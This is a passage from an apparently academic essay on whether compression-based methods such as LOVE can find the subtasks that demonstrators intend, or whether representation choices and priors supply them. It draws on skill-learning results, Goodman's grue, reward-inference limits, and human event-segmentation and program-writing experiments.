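| Likelihood and number of skills used | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Likelihood and both factors (LOVE) | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Another likelihood method, DDO, scored 0.32, or 0.35 with the three-step minimum skill length. All these methods had the same recordings, including the "pick up" action, so the representation alone can't explain LOVE's success. LOVE also had this minimum during training, but adding it hardly helped the other methods.

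However, a simple penalty on the number of skills used was enough to reach 0.86. In this grid, most of the improvement over likelihood comes from preferring fewer segments. Measuring the segments' names in bits adds comparatively little.

The designers also influenced the result by omitting the list of objects to collect from the recordings. After each pick-up, the recorded state doesn't show which object comes next, so a new skill name has to supply that information. If the state had included the next object on the list, a single skill, "go to the listed object and pick it up", could have reproduced every demonstration. Naming the only skill takes zero bits, however often it restarts, so LOVE's objective would have given no reason to place a boundary anywhere. Omitting the list is realistic, because an observer usually can't see a demonstrator's plans, but it is still a choice of representation.

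Other results suggest that the variables did not dictate which skills were learned. The skills showed little relation to object type, even though the representation had a separate layer for each of the ten types. They tended to differ in where the object was, with one specialising in objects above the agent, for example. The agent regularly used only seven of the ten available skills, so naming one took at most 2.8 bits on average, compared with 3.3 bits for naming one of ten equally common types.

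### Removing parts of the representation

Jiang and colleagues also compared LOVE with an earlier compression method by Zhang and colleagues, in which a skill is a fixed sequence of actions that can't respond to the state. Zhang's method scored 0.48 in the same grid. The action record still contained every "pick up", but the walk to an object depends on where the object is, so fixed sequences rarely recur. The two methods also differ in what they compress, which may explain some of the gap.

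A second version of the task replaced the grid's layers with panoramic colour images from the agent's point of view. Jiang and colleagues report that LOVE again learned skills that each go to an object and pick it up. With these skills, an agent learned to collect four objects in order, although the demonstrations contained only two. So LOVE doesn't need a separate layer for each type of object. This version was a weaker test of the boundaries, though, because "pick up" was still one of the five actions and Jiang and colleagues give no boundary scores for it.

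"Learning Options via Compression" comes closest to a test without boundary markers in a simpler experiment with no actions and no minimum skill length. Each sequence had 18 coloured frames and was built from three patterns: three yellow frames, three blue or three green. The patterns were drawn independently, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so a pattern follows itself 36% of the time, with no visible change at the boundary. A rule that cuts at every change of colour would find 64% of the boundaries between patterns, or 70% if the start of the sequence also counts as a boundary. LOVE, the paper's method, found 85%, and 99% of the boundaries it placed were correct. It must therefore have used the regular length of the patterns to find some of the boundaries where the colour didn't change. But the sequences consisted of the kind of repeated block that the model is designed to find.

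LOVE's code also leaves out the length of its neural networks, so any structure the designers built into the networks adds nothing to the total. One such choice is the maximum number of skills. F1 fell to 0.35 with a maximum of two, but was at least 0.92 with any maximum from 10 to 50, so the designers didn't need to know the right number in advance.

### The carrying rule

The symbols that Xu and colleagues wrote for household tasks encode the grasp more directly, because the symbol for "go to" and "open" changes from "explore" to "transport" once the agent is carrying something. In their example, the agent puts a clean ladle on a countertop. It goes to a drawer (explore), opens it (explore), takes the ladle (take), goes to the sink (transport), cleans the ladle (transform), goes to the countertop (transport) and puts the ladle down (deliver).

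The carrying rule can change the shortest decomposition. Suppose that in each of two identical demonstrations, the agent makes three moves, takes an item, makes three more moves and puts it down. The table uses Xu and colleagues' code, with at most four symbols per phrase, and again leaves out the storage of single symbols. In the second alphabet, one symbol covers all moves.

| Alphabet | Shortest decomposition | Bits |
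|---|---|---|
| With the carrying rule | three explores and take; three transports and deliver | 33.8 |
| One symbol for all moves | three moves; take; three moves; deliver | 26.6 |

With the carrying rule, the only boundary comes just after the grasp. Without it, "three moves" is a single skill that occurs twice, and the grasp has a boundary on each side. The difference disappears with a third demonstration, because storing two longer phrases then takes fewer bits in either alphabet.

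The carrying rule doesn't always produce a boundary at the grasp. Suppose the agent searches one or two places and sometimes cleans the item before delivering it. With two demonstrations of each of the four combinations, the shortest description stores explore-take-transport as a single phrase, which spans the grasp. This description is 74.1 bits long, compared with 84.3 for the best dictionary that cuts just after the grasp. The sequence doesn't vary at the grasp, because "take" always comes between "explore" and "transport".

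The rule constrains the labels more tightly, because no dictionary in this alphabet can treat walking to the drawer and walking to the sink as the same skill. The rule already encodes the difference between searching and carrying, so an engineer would be wrong to report that the method "discovered" it.

### Segments that a language model proposes

Language models can supply structure without hand-written rules. In the system by Fu and colleagues, GPT-4 receives the goal of a household task and the list of actions, each named in words, and proposes short segments with descriptions. The prompt instructs it to put at most five actions in each segment. A second stage, trained partly to compress, can merge these segments but not split them.

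In an example from Fu and colleagues, GPT-4 divided 44 actions for placing a microwaved apple slice on a table into 13 pieces. A sequence of 44 actions has 43 possible boundaries, and so 2⁴³, or about 8.8 trillion, possible segmentations. GPT-4's division leaves only 12 of those boundaries and 4,096 segmentations. Ruling out the other 31 boundaries provides 31 bits of information about the segmentation before the second stage begins. One of the pieces is "pick up butterknife and slice apple". If the demonstrator thought of picking up the knife and slicing the apple as separate subtasks, the second stage can't recover the boundary between them.

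Without the proposals, the system learned one short task perfectly but failed completely on five others. The proposals alone were not enough to match the full system, which solved 43% of new tasks on average in a grid world. A simpler system that turned GPT-4's segments directly into skills solved 36%, and the full system with only the compression term removed solved 40%. These figures measure success on tasks, so they don't show whether the boundaries were the intended ones.

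Fu and colleagues found the same five skills in three training runs with different random starting points. This agreement is unlikely to be due to chance, but all three runs used GPT-4's segments, so mistakes in those segments could have affected all three results.

The charge of circularity only partly applies to this system. The designers didn't choose the boundaries, and the goal given to GPT-4 is real information about what the demonstrator was trying to do. GPT-4 presumably learned about household subtasks from people's descriptions of such tasks, which are evidence from outside these recordings. But the 31 bits came from GPT-4, so they shouldn't count as evidence that compression can find subtasks.

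### "Grue" and the choice of vocabulary

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem since Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". *The Problem of Model Selection and Scientific Realism* (Larski, 2012) uses a version in which an object is grue at a given time if it is green and the year is before 2100, or blue and the year is 2100 or later. "Bleen" means blue before 2100 and green from 2100 on. Every emerald seen so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue".

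The hypothesis that emeralds are green seems simpler than the hypothesis that they are "grue" (green until 2100, then blue), but only in a language that has a word for green. Suppose a colour word takes 3 bits and a year takes 10. In English, "green" takes 3 bits and "green until 2100, then blue" takes 16. For someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" instead, grue takes 3 bits and green, which is "grue until 2100, then bleen", takes 16. Grue is then the shorter hypothesis by 13 bits, and observing emeralds before 2100 can't change that, because both hypotheses predict the same observations until then.

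The carrying rule has the same form. "Explore" can be defined in raw commands as "go to, while the hands are empty", and "go to" can be defined in Xu and colleagues' symbols as "explore while the hands are empty, transport while they are full". Each vocabulary looks contrived when it is defined in terms of the other.

Larski describes a dispute over whether statistical criteria for choosing models depend on the language used. The Akaike information criterion, for example, rewards a family of hypotheses for fitting the data and penalises it for each adjustable coefficient. De Vito argued that the number of coefficients depends on the language, because the year 2100 appears in the grue hypothesis in English but in the green hypothesis in a language where "grue" is a basic term. Malcolm Forster replied that the year isn't adjustable in either case, since each hypothesis fixes it. Even if it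 were adjustable, observations made before the change could not help to estimate it. The criterion's ranking therefore doesn't change with the language, but it doesn't place green above grue either.

De Vito also pointed out that a change of coordinates can turn a family of parabolas into a family of straight lines. Forster answered that if one family is part of another, it is still part of it after a one-to-one conversion, so it can't become the more complex of the two. This helps when comparing one constant-speed piece with two, because the two-piece family includes every one-piece path, but not when choosing between straight lines in centimetres and straight lines in logarithms, since neither family contains the other.

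Dowe and colleagues reply more generally that, in their version of two-part coding, a one-to-one change of language leaves the message length the same as long as the prior probabilities change with it. Green still takes 3 bits and grue 16, whatever the words for them. The engineer then has to justify the prior probabilities instead of the vocabulary. Dowe and colleagues accept this, and say that the sender and receiver should agree on a language that gives shorter codes to the theories they are more likely to assert.

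On this view, it is correct to choose variables in which likely subtasks are short. It would be a mistake, though, to count the belief that those subtasks are likely twice, once in the code and again as a discovery. In the eight deliveries, for example, storing GRRD instead of the intended dictionary saved 19.7 bits. Ten of those bits came from storage lengths, which the code had fixed before the first recording, and only 9.7 came from describing the demonstrations.

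The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1983 that some vocabularies are better than others for reasons that don't depend on anyone's beliefs. He held that certain properties, which he called natural, mark real similarities between things, and that theories should be compared for simplicity only when they are written in terms of those properties. This would favour green over grue. It helps less with demonstrations, because Lewis's perfectly natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Both "go to" and "transport" would have very long definitions in those terms, and the one with the shorter definition need not be closer to what the demonstrator intended.

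### From behaviour to intention

In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that a preference for simplicity isn't enough to work out what someone wants from what they do. They describe behaviour as the result of a reward, which is what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns the reward into actions. Many combinations of planner and reward produce the same behaviour. One is a perfect planner with a reward for doing exactly what the agent did. Another is a planner that always does the worst thing, with the opposite reward. In a third, the planner ignores the reward and produces the behaviour anyway.

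Each of these pairs consists of the shortest description of the behaviour and a short formula, so it takes only slightly more bits than that description alone. A true account of a person's wants and mistakes contains information that the behaviour doesn't, so Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to be longer. More observations don't help distinguish the true account from these pairs, because they all predict the same behaviour.

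A recorded demonstration may not show which subtasks the person intended. Suppose someone carries a cup towards the left shelf, stops, and then puts it on the right shelf. They may have meant to check the left shelf first, which would make two subtasks, or they may have meant to use only the right shelf and made a mistake. The recording is the same in both cases. To choose between them, an engineer needs an assumption about people, such as how often they go to the wrong shelf.

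A method for finding intended subtasks therefore has to include some assumption from outside the recordings. Anyone who calls such a method circular has to show that its assumption would have produced the same answer whatever the demonstrator intended, since merely including an assumption doesn't make the method circular.

### Fixing the language first

One safeguard is to choose the representation before seeing the demonstrations. Fatollahi and Alishahi (2022), in *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection*, explain why the order matters. Suppose a researcher fits a cubic curve to some data, then creates a "family" that contains only the best-fitting cubic. This family has an excellent fit and no adjustable coefficients, so it scores better than families that do have them. Now suppose a theory had predicted exactly that curve before anyone collected the data. The curve, the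 data and the scores are the same, but this time the fit is strong evidence for the curve.

Fatollahi and Alishahi conclude that weighing simplicity against fit is reliable only if there was a reason, independent of the current data, to consider each candidate. Larski recommends that researchers who already know the data choose their candidates as if they had forgotten it. An engineer can do this by publishing the variables, piece class and code before recording anyone, or by taking them from earlier work. Jiang and colleagues took their grid world from an earlier study of skill learning, so they didn't design it around LOVE. But that study was also about dividing tasks into skills, and its designers may well have had the pick-ups in mind.

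Fatollahi and Alishahi also warn against considering too many candidate representations without a reason for each. If an unsuitable representation has a 10% chance of matching the human labels closely, and matches are independent, an engineer who tries 20 of them has an 88% chance of finding at least one match. Description length doesn't correct for this if the engineer chooses the representation by its agreement with the labels.

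### Counting the design choices

The number of alternatives open to the designer limits how much information a design can contain. Xu and colleagues' household alphabet sorts 12 command verbs into five groups, and the carrying rule splits two of the verbs in two, making 14 items. There are about 40 million ways to sort 14 items into five groups, so picking one takes 25 bits. That excludes the decision to split verbs by whether the agent is carrying something rather than, say, by which room it is in. But most of these groupings make no sense, so the designer probably chose among far fewer.

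Twenty-five bits are far too few to list the intended segmentation of each demonstration in a large set. The ladle task has seven commands and six possible boundaries, so specifying any segmentation of it takes 6 bits, and a thousand such tasks would take 6,000. If a five-symbol alphabet leads to the intended boundaries in all of them, the boundaries must follow some regular pattern.

But a designer can supply a regular pattern in very few bits. In LOVE's grid, naming one of the five actions takes 2.3 bits, and cutting after every occurrence of the right action gives every reference boundary in all 2,000 demonstrations. A low bit count therefore rules out memorised answers, but not a rule supplied by the designer.

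### Scrambling the symbols and changing the task

Scrambling the alphabet tests whether the meaning of the symbols matters. When Xu and colleagues used random symbols for the number puzzle, compression helped less but still helped. A more targeted test would change only the suspected rule. In the household tasks, the symbol for "go to" could depend on whether the agent has made an odd or even number of moves instead of on whether it is carrying something. The alphabet would stay the same size, but the change of symbol would no longer coincide with the grasp. If a boundary still appeared at the grasp, the carrying rule could not be its only source.

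Scrambling can't show whether the representation supplies a helpful general assumption or the answer itself, because it destroys both. To find out, the engineer can keep the representation fixed and change the demonstrator's goal.

LOVE's grid world would suit such a test. Suppose the ten types of object form five fixed pairs, such as a key and its box, and the demonstrator always collects both members of a pair in the same order. Each demonstration covers two pairs. With one skill per object, the code needs four names at about 3.3 bits each, or 13.3 bits in total. With one skill per pair, it needs two names at about 2.3 bits each, or 4.6 bits. If a method's cuts depend on the demonstrator's choices, they should now fall after every second pick-up, whereas if they depend only on the action alphabet, which still includes "pick up", they would continue to fall after every pick-up.

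The results would also show how much evidence a match provides. Suppose a method cuts after every pick-up in 95% of demonstrations by people collecting single objects, and in 90% of those by people collecting pairs. Seeing such cuts in a new recording then multiplies the odds that the person was collecting single objects rather than pairs by only 1.06, which is less than a tenth of a bit of evidence. If the rate for pairs were 10%, the factor would be 9.5, or 3.2 bits. The representation and the subtasks its designer had in mind could be the same in both cases.

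## How the demonstrators themselves divide a task

The person steering the robot arm already thinks about the task in some way, and the intended subtasks exist only in that person's terms. One answer to the charge of circularity is therefore to describe the task using the variables, pieces and names that the demonstrator uses to plan. If an engineer records "the cup is held" because people plan in terms of holding things, the reason for that choice doesn't depend on the boundaries it produces.

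Evidence about that language has to come from a source other than the segmentation being tested. If the engineer concludes that people think in predicates because predicates give the expected boundaries, the argument is circular again.

### Where viewers see boundaries

Psychologists often show people a film and ask them to press a button whenever one event ends and another begins (Kurby and Zacks, 2008). Viewers usually do this twice, once for the smallest units that seem natural (fine boundaries) and once for the largest (coarse boundaries).

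Movement predicts many of these marks. In an early experiment, Newtson and colleagues coded an actor's pose once a second and found that boundaries tended to fall at larger changes of pose. *Using movement and intentions to understand human activity* (2009) tracked the movements of a person who folded laundry, built a house out of blocks and assembled a video game system. Changes in movement, such as the speed and acceleration of body parts, were strongly associated with viewers' boundaries. The association was stronger for fine boundaries than for coarse ones, and stronger when viewers watched simplified animations instead of the films.

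Coarse boundaries seem to depend more on objects. In *Segmenting Ambiguous Events*, Martin and Tversky (2003) write that the coarse units of an activity like making a bed follow objects or their parts, while the fine units follow separate actions on them. In *Touching events predict human action segmentation in brain and behavior*, Pomp (2021) reports that a model based on when things touch and separate predicts viewers' boundaries with high accuracy. This model is much like the object-motion rules for robots. An engineer might therefore use hand poses to find fine subtasks and object states to find coarse ones.

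Viewers' beliefs also affect where they mark boundaries. *Using movement and intentions to understand simple events* (Zacks, 2004) used simple animations of moving shapes. According to Killingsworth (2011), participants who were told that the movements were random marked more boundaries, and these matched specific features of the movement. Because believing that someone intended the movements changed the segmentation, no function of the recorded positions alone can reproduce both sets of marks.

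In the same experiment, people marked boundaries even when they thought nobody had intended anything, so viewers' boundaries aren't the same as the actor's intentions. *A goal bias in action* (2017) comes closer to intentions. It found that the boundaries adults perceive in an Olympic figure skating routine line up with the starts and ends of goal-directed actions. But experts identified the parts of the routine by rewatching it, so the study compared two groups of observers, and the skater may have divided the routine differently.

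The number of boundaries depends on the instructions. In *IBES*, viewers divided a scenario with a notebook into an average of 4.6 coarse or 12.0 fine segments, and one with a pump into 6.1 coarse or 18.1 fine segments. What counts as "fine" also varies between datasets. In *Multiple event segmentation mechanisms in the human brain*, thirty people marked fine boundaries in films of everyday activities, and the median event lasted 22.2 seconds. The median subtask in the robot dataset FineART lasts 8.6 seconds.

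*Event perception*, an overview of this research, describes good agreement between observers about where boundaries fall, but the agreement isn't complete. In *Dynamic prediction during perception of everyday events*, the researchers had to use each viewer's own boundaries, because the same contact with an object could be near a boundary for one viewer and not for another.

### The shortest code for every journey

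Viewers only watch a task, so planning experiments may be more informative about the people who perform it. In *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014) treat a set of tasks as a graph whose points are states of the world and whose lines are actions that lead from one state to another. They divide the graph into regions and store a route from each region to each of its exits. The best division gives the shortest code for the optimal solutions to all the tasks. They prove that this division also minimises the geometric mean of the number of attempts needed to find those solutions by trial and error.

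Their first experiment used a town of ten locations with three neighbours each, made of two halves joined by a single road. In a simplified version of their code, choosing one of three neighbours takes 1.58 bits, so describing all 222 steps in the 90 possible journeys takes 352 bits. Storing a route across the road for each half adds a fourth option, so each choice takes 2 bits, but a traveller then needs only one choice to reach the other half. This reduces the number of choices to 162, which take 324 bits. Storing the routes takes another 16 bits, for a total of 340, so dividing the town at the road saves 12 bits.

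Forty people learned the town's layout by naming the neighbours of one location after another, without seeing a map. They then chose where to put a bus stop that they could ride to from anywhere. After an adjustment for chance, they picked the two locations at the ends of the road 4.4 times as often as the others.

Two further experiments, with 10 and 21 people, used another town with a bottleneck and didn't mention bus stops. When participants had to name the locations on a route in any order, they tended to name the bottleneck first. They were also quicker to judge whether it lay on a route. In the last experiment, 35 people solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. Some problems had two equally short solutions, one of which crossed fewer boundaries between the predicted regions. Seventeen people mostly chose the solution with fewer crossings, and seven mostly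 chose the other.

These results support description length as an account of how people divide a task, but only once the graph is given. The experimenters built the town and trained the participants on its layout. The cup task comes with no such graph. If the states are hand positions, grasping the cup isn't a step in the graph. If the state also records where the cup is, and the cup can stand only on the table or the shelf, the graph has three layers, one for each resting place and one for carrying. The only links between layers are grasping and releasing the cup. These links are bottlenecks like the road, so the same method would favour boundaries there.

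### Subgoals that make planning easier

People may also divide a task to reduce the effort of planning. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, give the example of walking from work to a post office. If you know the way from a café to the post office, it may be easier to plan a route to the café first, even if going through the café is slightly longer. Their model scores a set of subgoals by the length of the resulting paths plus the time a search algorithm needs to find them.

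The best subgoals therefore depend on the search algorithm. A search that looks one step ahead, then two, then three, and so on finishes sooner if it can stop at a midpoint and start again. A random walk takes longer with that subgoal, because it might otherwise have reached the goal without passing through the midpoint.

Correa and colleagues tested the model on 806 people, each of whom learned one of 30 networks of eight locations. After making 30 long journeys, mixed with short ones, participants answered questions about how they would plan other journeys. For the explicit question, they named the location they would set as a subgoal, and for the implicit one, a location they would visit on the way. The table compares how well each account predicted the answers with random choice, using a likelihood-ratio statistic (higher is better).

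| Account of subgoals | Explicit question | Implicit question |
|---|---|---|
| Locations on the most shortest paths | 5,598 | 4,666 |
| Planning cost, gradually deeper search | 5,183 | 3,941 |
| Planning cost, breadth-first search | 4,413 | 3,403 |
| Shortest code (Solway and colleagues) | 3,930 | 3,073 |
| Locations visited most often | 3,223 | 2,673 |
| Planning cost, random walk | 687 | 1,822 |

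The simple rule in the first row makes predictions close to those of the second row, and Correa and colleagues suggest that people use something like this rule as a shortcut. The shortest code did worse than two of the three planning-cost models, but the comparison may put it at a slight disadvantage. It produces regions, which Correa and colleagues had to convert into single locations by weighting every location on a region's edge equally.

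The planning-cost account is discouraging for someone segmenting demonstrations, because a path may not reveal the demonstrator's subgoals. If the café lies on the shortest route anyway, a person who planned via the café and one who planned the whole route at once take the same path. Timing may distinguish them, since participants responded more slowly at the locations they later named as subgoals, but Correa and colleagues caution that they did not design the experiment to measure this. If the finding holds up, some hesitations are evidence of a boundary, and a language that discards timing would lose that evidence.

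### Programs that people wrote for a robot

In all these experiments, researchers infer the division from indirect signs. Correa, Sanborn and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation*, instead had people write their plans as programs. They used Lightbot, a game in which a robot on a grid has to switch on every light. Programs can use five actions (Walk, Jump, Turn Left, Turn Right and Activate Light) and call up to four subroutines, which participants define themselves. A subroutine is equivalent to a phrase in a skill dictionary, except that it can also call other subroutines.

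The analysis covers 171 people who had taken at most three college courses in programming. Each received ten puzzles and a bonus that was larger for shorter programs. Program length is the total number of instructions in the main program and all subroutines. In one puzzle, a common solution needs 18 actions. Storing "Walk, Walk, Walk, Activate Light" as a subroutine and calling it three times cuts the program to 13 instructions. In general, a subroutine of ℓ instructions called u times saves ℓ(u − 1) − u instructions.

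Another program for the same puzzle is as short as the first, at 13 instructions, and needs only 15 actions, but fewer people wrote it. It calls its subroutine only twice. In a different puzzle, the common program was longer than an alternative that produced the same actions, but it called a single short subroutine more often.

Correa and colleagues explain this with a preference for subroutines that the program has already used. After n calls, of which n_k went to subroutine k, the next call has the following probabilities:

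$$P(\text{new subroutine}) = \frac{\alpha}{n+\alpha}, \qquad P(\text{subroutine } k) = \frac{n_k}{n+\alpha}.$$

The constant α controls how readily people create new subroutines. If α = 1 and a program has called only one subroutine, the probability of calling that subroutine a second time is ½, and a third time ⅔.

They compared this model with one that penalises each instruction (program length) and one that penalises each action the robot takes. The table gives the Bayesian information criterion, which combines fit with a penalty for adjustable coefficients. Lower values are better. The last column expresses the fit alone as the number of bits needed to encode the programs that people wrote.

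| Model | Information criterion | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 43,419 | 31,320 |
| Program length | 33,582 | 24,219 |
| Number of actions | 31,769 | 22,911 |
| Program length and actions | 30,549 | 22,026 |
| Reuse | 26,987 | 19,451 |
| Reuse and actions | 25,680 | 18,503 |

Program length predicts people's programs much better than random choice does, by about 7,100 bits. The reuse model improves on that by another 4,800 bits, and a version of it was the best model for each of the ten puzzles. The bonus can't easily explain the reuse model's advantage, because Correa and colleagues paid for short programs, not for reuse.

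Their reuse model is also a description-length model, because any probability can be turned into a code length. Names in this code get shorter the more often the program uses them. With α = 1, the second call to a lone subroutine takes 1 bit and the third takes 0.58 bits, before counting the bits that mark each as a call. They describe the preference for reuse as going beyond minimum description length, which is true of the code they tested, where every instruction has the same length. The experiment is therefore evidence about which code fits people's plans, and it counts against codes like that of Xu and colleagues, which give every name in the dictionary the same number of bits.

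The number of actions was a better predictor of participants' programs than program length was, even though the bonus depended on length. *Representational efficiency outweighs action efficiency in human program induction* (2018), an earlier study of the same game, found the opposite. Correa and colleagues suggest that their participants may have found a short route first and compressed it afterwards, though the finished programs don't show whether they did. If so, the subroutines would describe a finished plan and might not be the subtasks that people had in mind while making it.

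In 28% of the programs, Correa and colleagues found subroutines that were called only once and moved their contents back into the program that called them. Such a subroutine makes the program one instruction longer and compresses nothing. Some were probably left over from editing, but others may have been subtasks that the writer wanted to keep separate for their own sake, so this step removed what may be the most relevant evidence. When Correa and colleagues analysed the unaltered programs, reuse still fit clearly better than program length (31,436 against 36,869), but the fitted α rose from about 4 to 68, which means a much greater readiness to create new subroutines.

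### The instruction set as a representation

The experimenters chose the five actions, and a different choice would have changed which subroutines were worth writing. Suppose the robot has to light the four corners of a square and walks two steps along each side. In Lightbot's language, each side is "Walk, Walk, Activate Light, Turn Right", so one subroutine and four calls make a program of 8 instructions. If the actions were steps north, east, south and west, the same plan would take 12 instructions, and no two sides would share a sequence, so the same person would write a flat list.

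Neither language has an instruction for "go to the nearest light", and nobody can define one in Lightbot because it has no way to make an action depend on what the robot sees. If participants thought in those terms, their programs could not show it. *Automatic discovery and description of human planning strategies* has a similar limitation. Its experiment makes people's planning steps visible, but an algorithm then describes their strategies in a language of logical predicates that the researchers wrote.

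Program-writing experiments can therefore show which code people prefer within a given alphabet, but they are weaker evidence about the alphabet. A more direct test would offer both kinds of movement instruction, count them equally toward program length, and record which ones people used. Correa and colleagues also acknowledge that merely offering reusable subroutines may have encouraged reuse. Their participants never carried out the actions themselves, and the researchers say they can't be sure how the submitted programs relate to the representations people use when they act.

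### Demonstrators with different languages, or none

The language may differ between people because it depends on what they have done before. *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026) models learners who keep a library of short programs. After each sequence, programs that have recurred become easier to reuse, so two people who saw the same sequences in a different order could encode the next one differently. An operator who has spent the morning stacking bowls may see "stack" as a single step where a newcomer sees several.

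Some demonstrators have no such language. The program behind Jiang and colleagues' grid-world demonstrations had a list of objects to collect, but no dictionary of skills. Recordings from such a program can still have a short description. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), a system wrote programs to predict the behaviour of scripted agents, people and language models. Higher accuracy was associated with shorter programs for all three, although the method did not reward shortness. The scripted agents were running programs, but the language models were presumably not running the ones that predicted them. A program that predicts a demonstrator well is therefore poor evidence that the demonstrator itself uses the program's language.

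*Human Priors in Hierarchical Program Induction* (Ho, Sanborn and colleagues, 2018) describes how people watching someone else also interpret that person's actions as the output of a program the person was probably following, whether or not there was one.

### Asking the demonstrator

An engineer can also ask demonstrators how they divide a task. In *Learning a Hierarchical Planner from Humans in Multiple Generations* (2023), users teach a system by stating a goal and adding a hint in ordinary words, and the system stores how each problem breaks down into smaller ones. For the cup task, the demonstrator might say "reach, grasp, carry, release, withdraw".

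Such an answer settles the names, their order and the level of detail, which compression alone cannot determine. It doesn't settle where the boundaries fall. A recording of 1,000 steps can be cut into five pieces in about 41 billion ways, so specifying the boundaries takes another 35 bits. Minimizing description length could locate them, and it would influence the structure far less than if it had to produce the whole decomposition.

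People's answers are only moderately reliable, however. In the 2023 experiment, Correa and colleagues looked at journeys that participants had both made and answered questions about, where several routes were equally short. The route a person had taken passed through the subgoal they later named 75.4% of the time, compared with 70.5% if they had chosen among the shortest routes at random. The difference is statistically clear but small. Correa and colleagues think the link was weakened by the delay of several minutes between the journey and the question. They had avoided asking during the journey because the question might have led people to pass through the place they named.

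### Changing the scene

The same movement can serve different purposes. Ansuini (2015) gives the example of two people who pick up a scalpel, one to heal and the other to hurt. Changing the scene can show which purpose a demonstrator has without relying on self-reports, but only if the two purposes would lead to different actions in the new scene.

Suppose a demonstrator always opens a drawer, takes out a spoon and stirs a cup. Opening the drawer may be part of getting the spoon, or it may be a separate subtask, such as leaving the drawer open for someone else. The engineer now puts the spoon on the table. If 90% of people who only want the spoon would leave the drawer shut, and 5% of those who also want the drawer open would leave it shut, then a shut drawer multiplies the odds that opening it was part of getting the spoon by 18, which is 4.2 bits of evidence from one demonstration. This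 demonstration also helps the compression method, because opening the drawer and taking the spoon no longer always occur together.

In the deliveries example, more recordings can't show whether the grasp ends the fetching or begins the delivering. But the engineer could ask the demonstrator to do only the first half of the task and then stop. A demonstrator who counts the grasp as part of fetching would stop with the item in hand, and one who counts it as part of delivering would stop beside the item. Asking them to "fetch the item" wouldn't test this, because the phrase already implies that they should pick it up.

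Most of these changes also work on demonstrators that can't answer questions. If a trained robot policy still opens the drawer when the spoon is lying on the table, "open the drawer to get the spoon" is the wrong description of what it does, however few bits that description takes.
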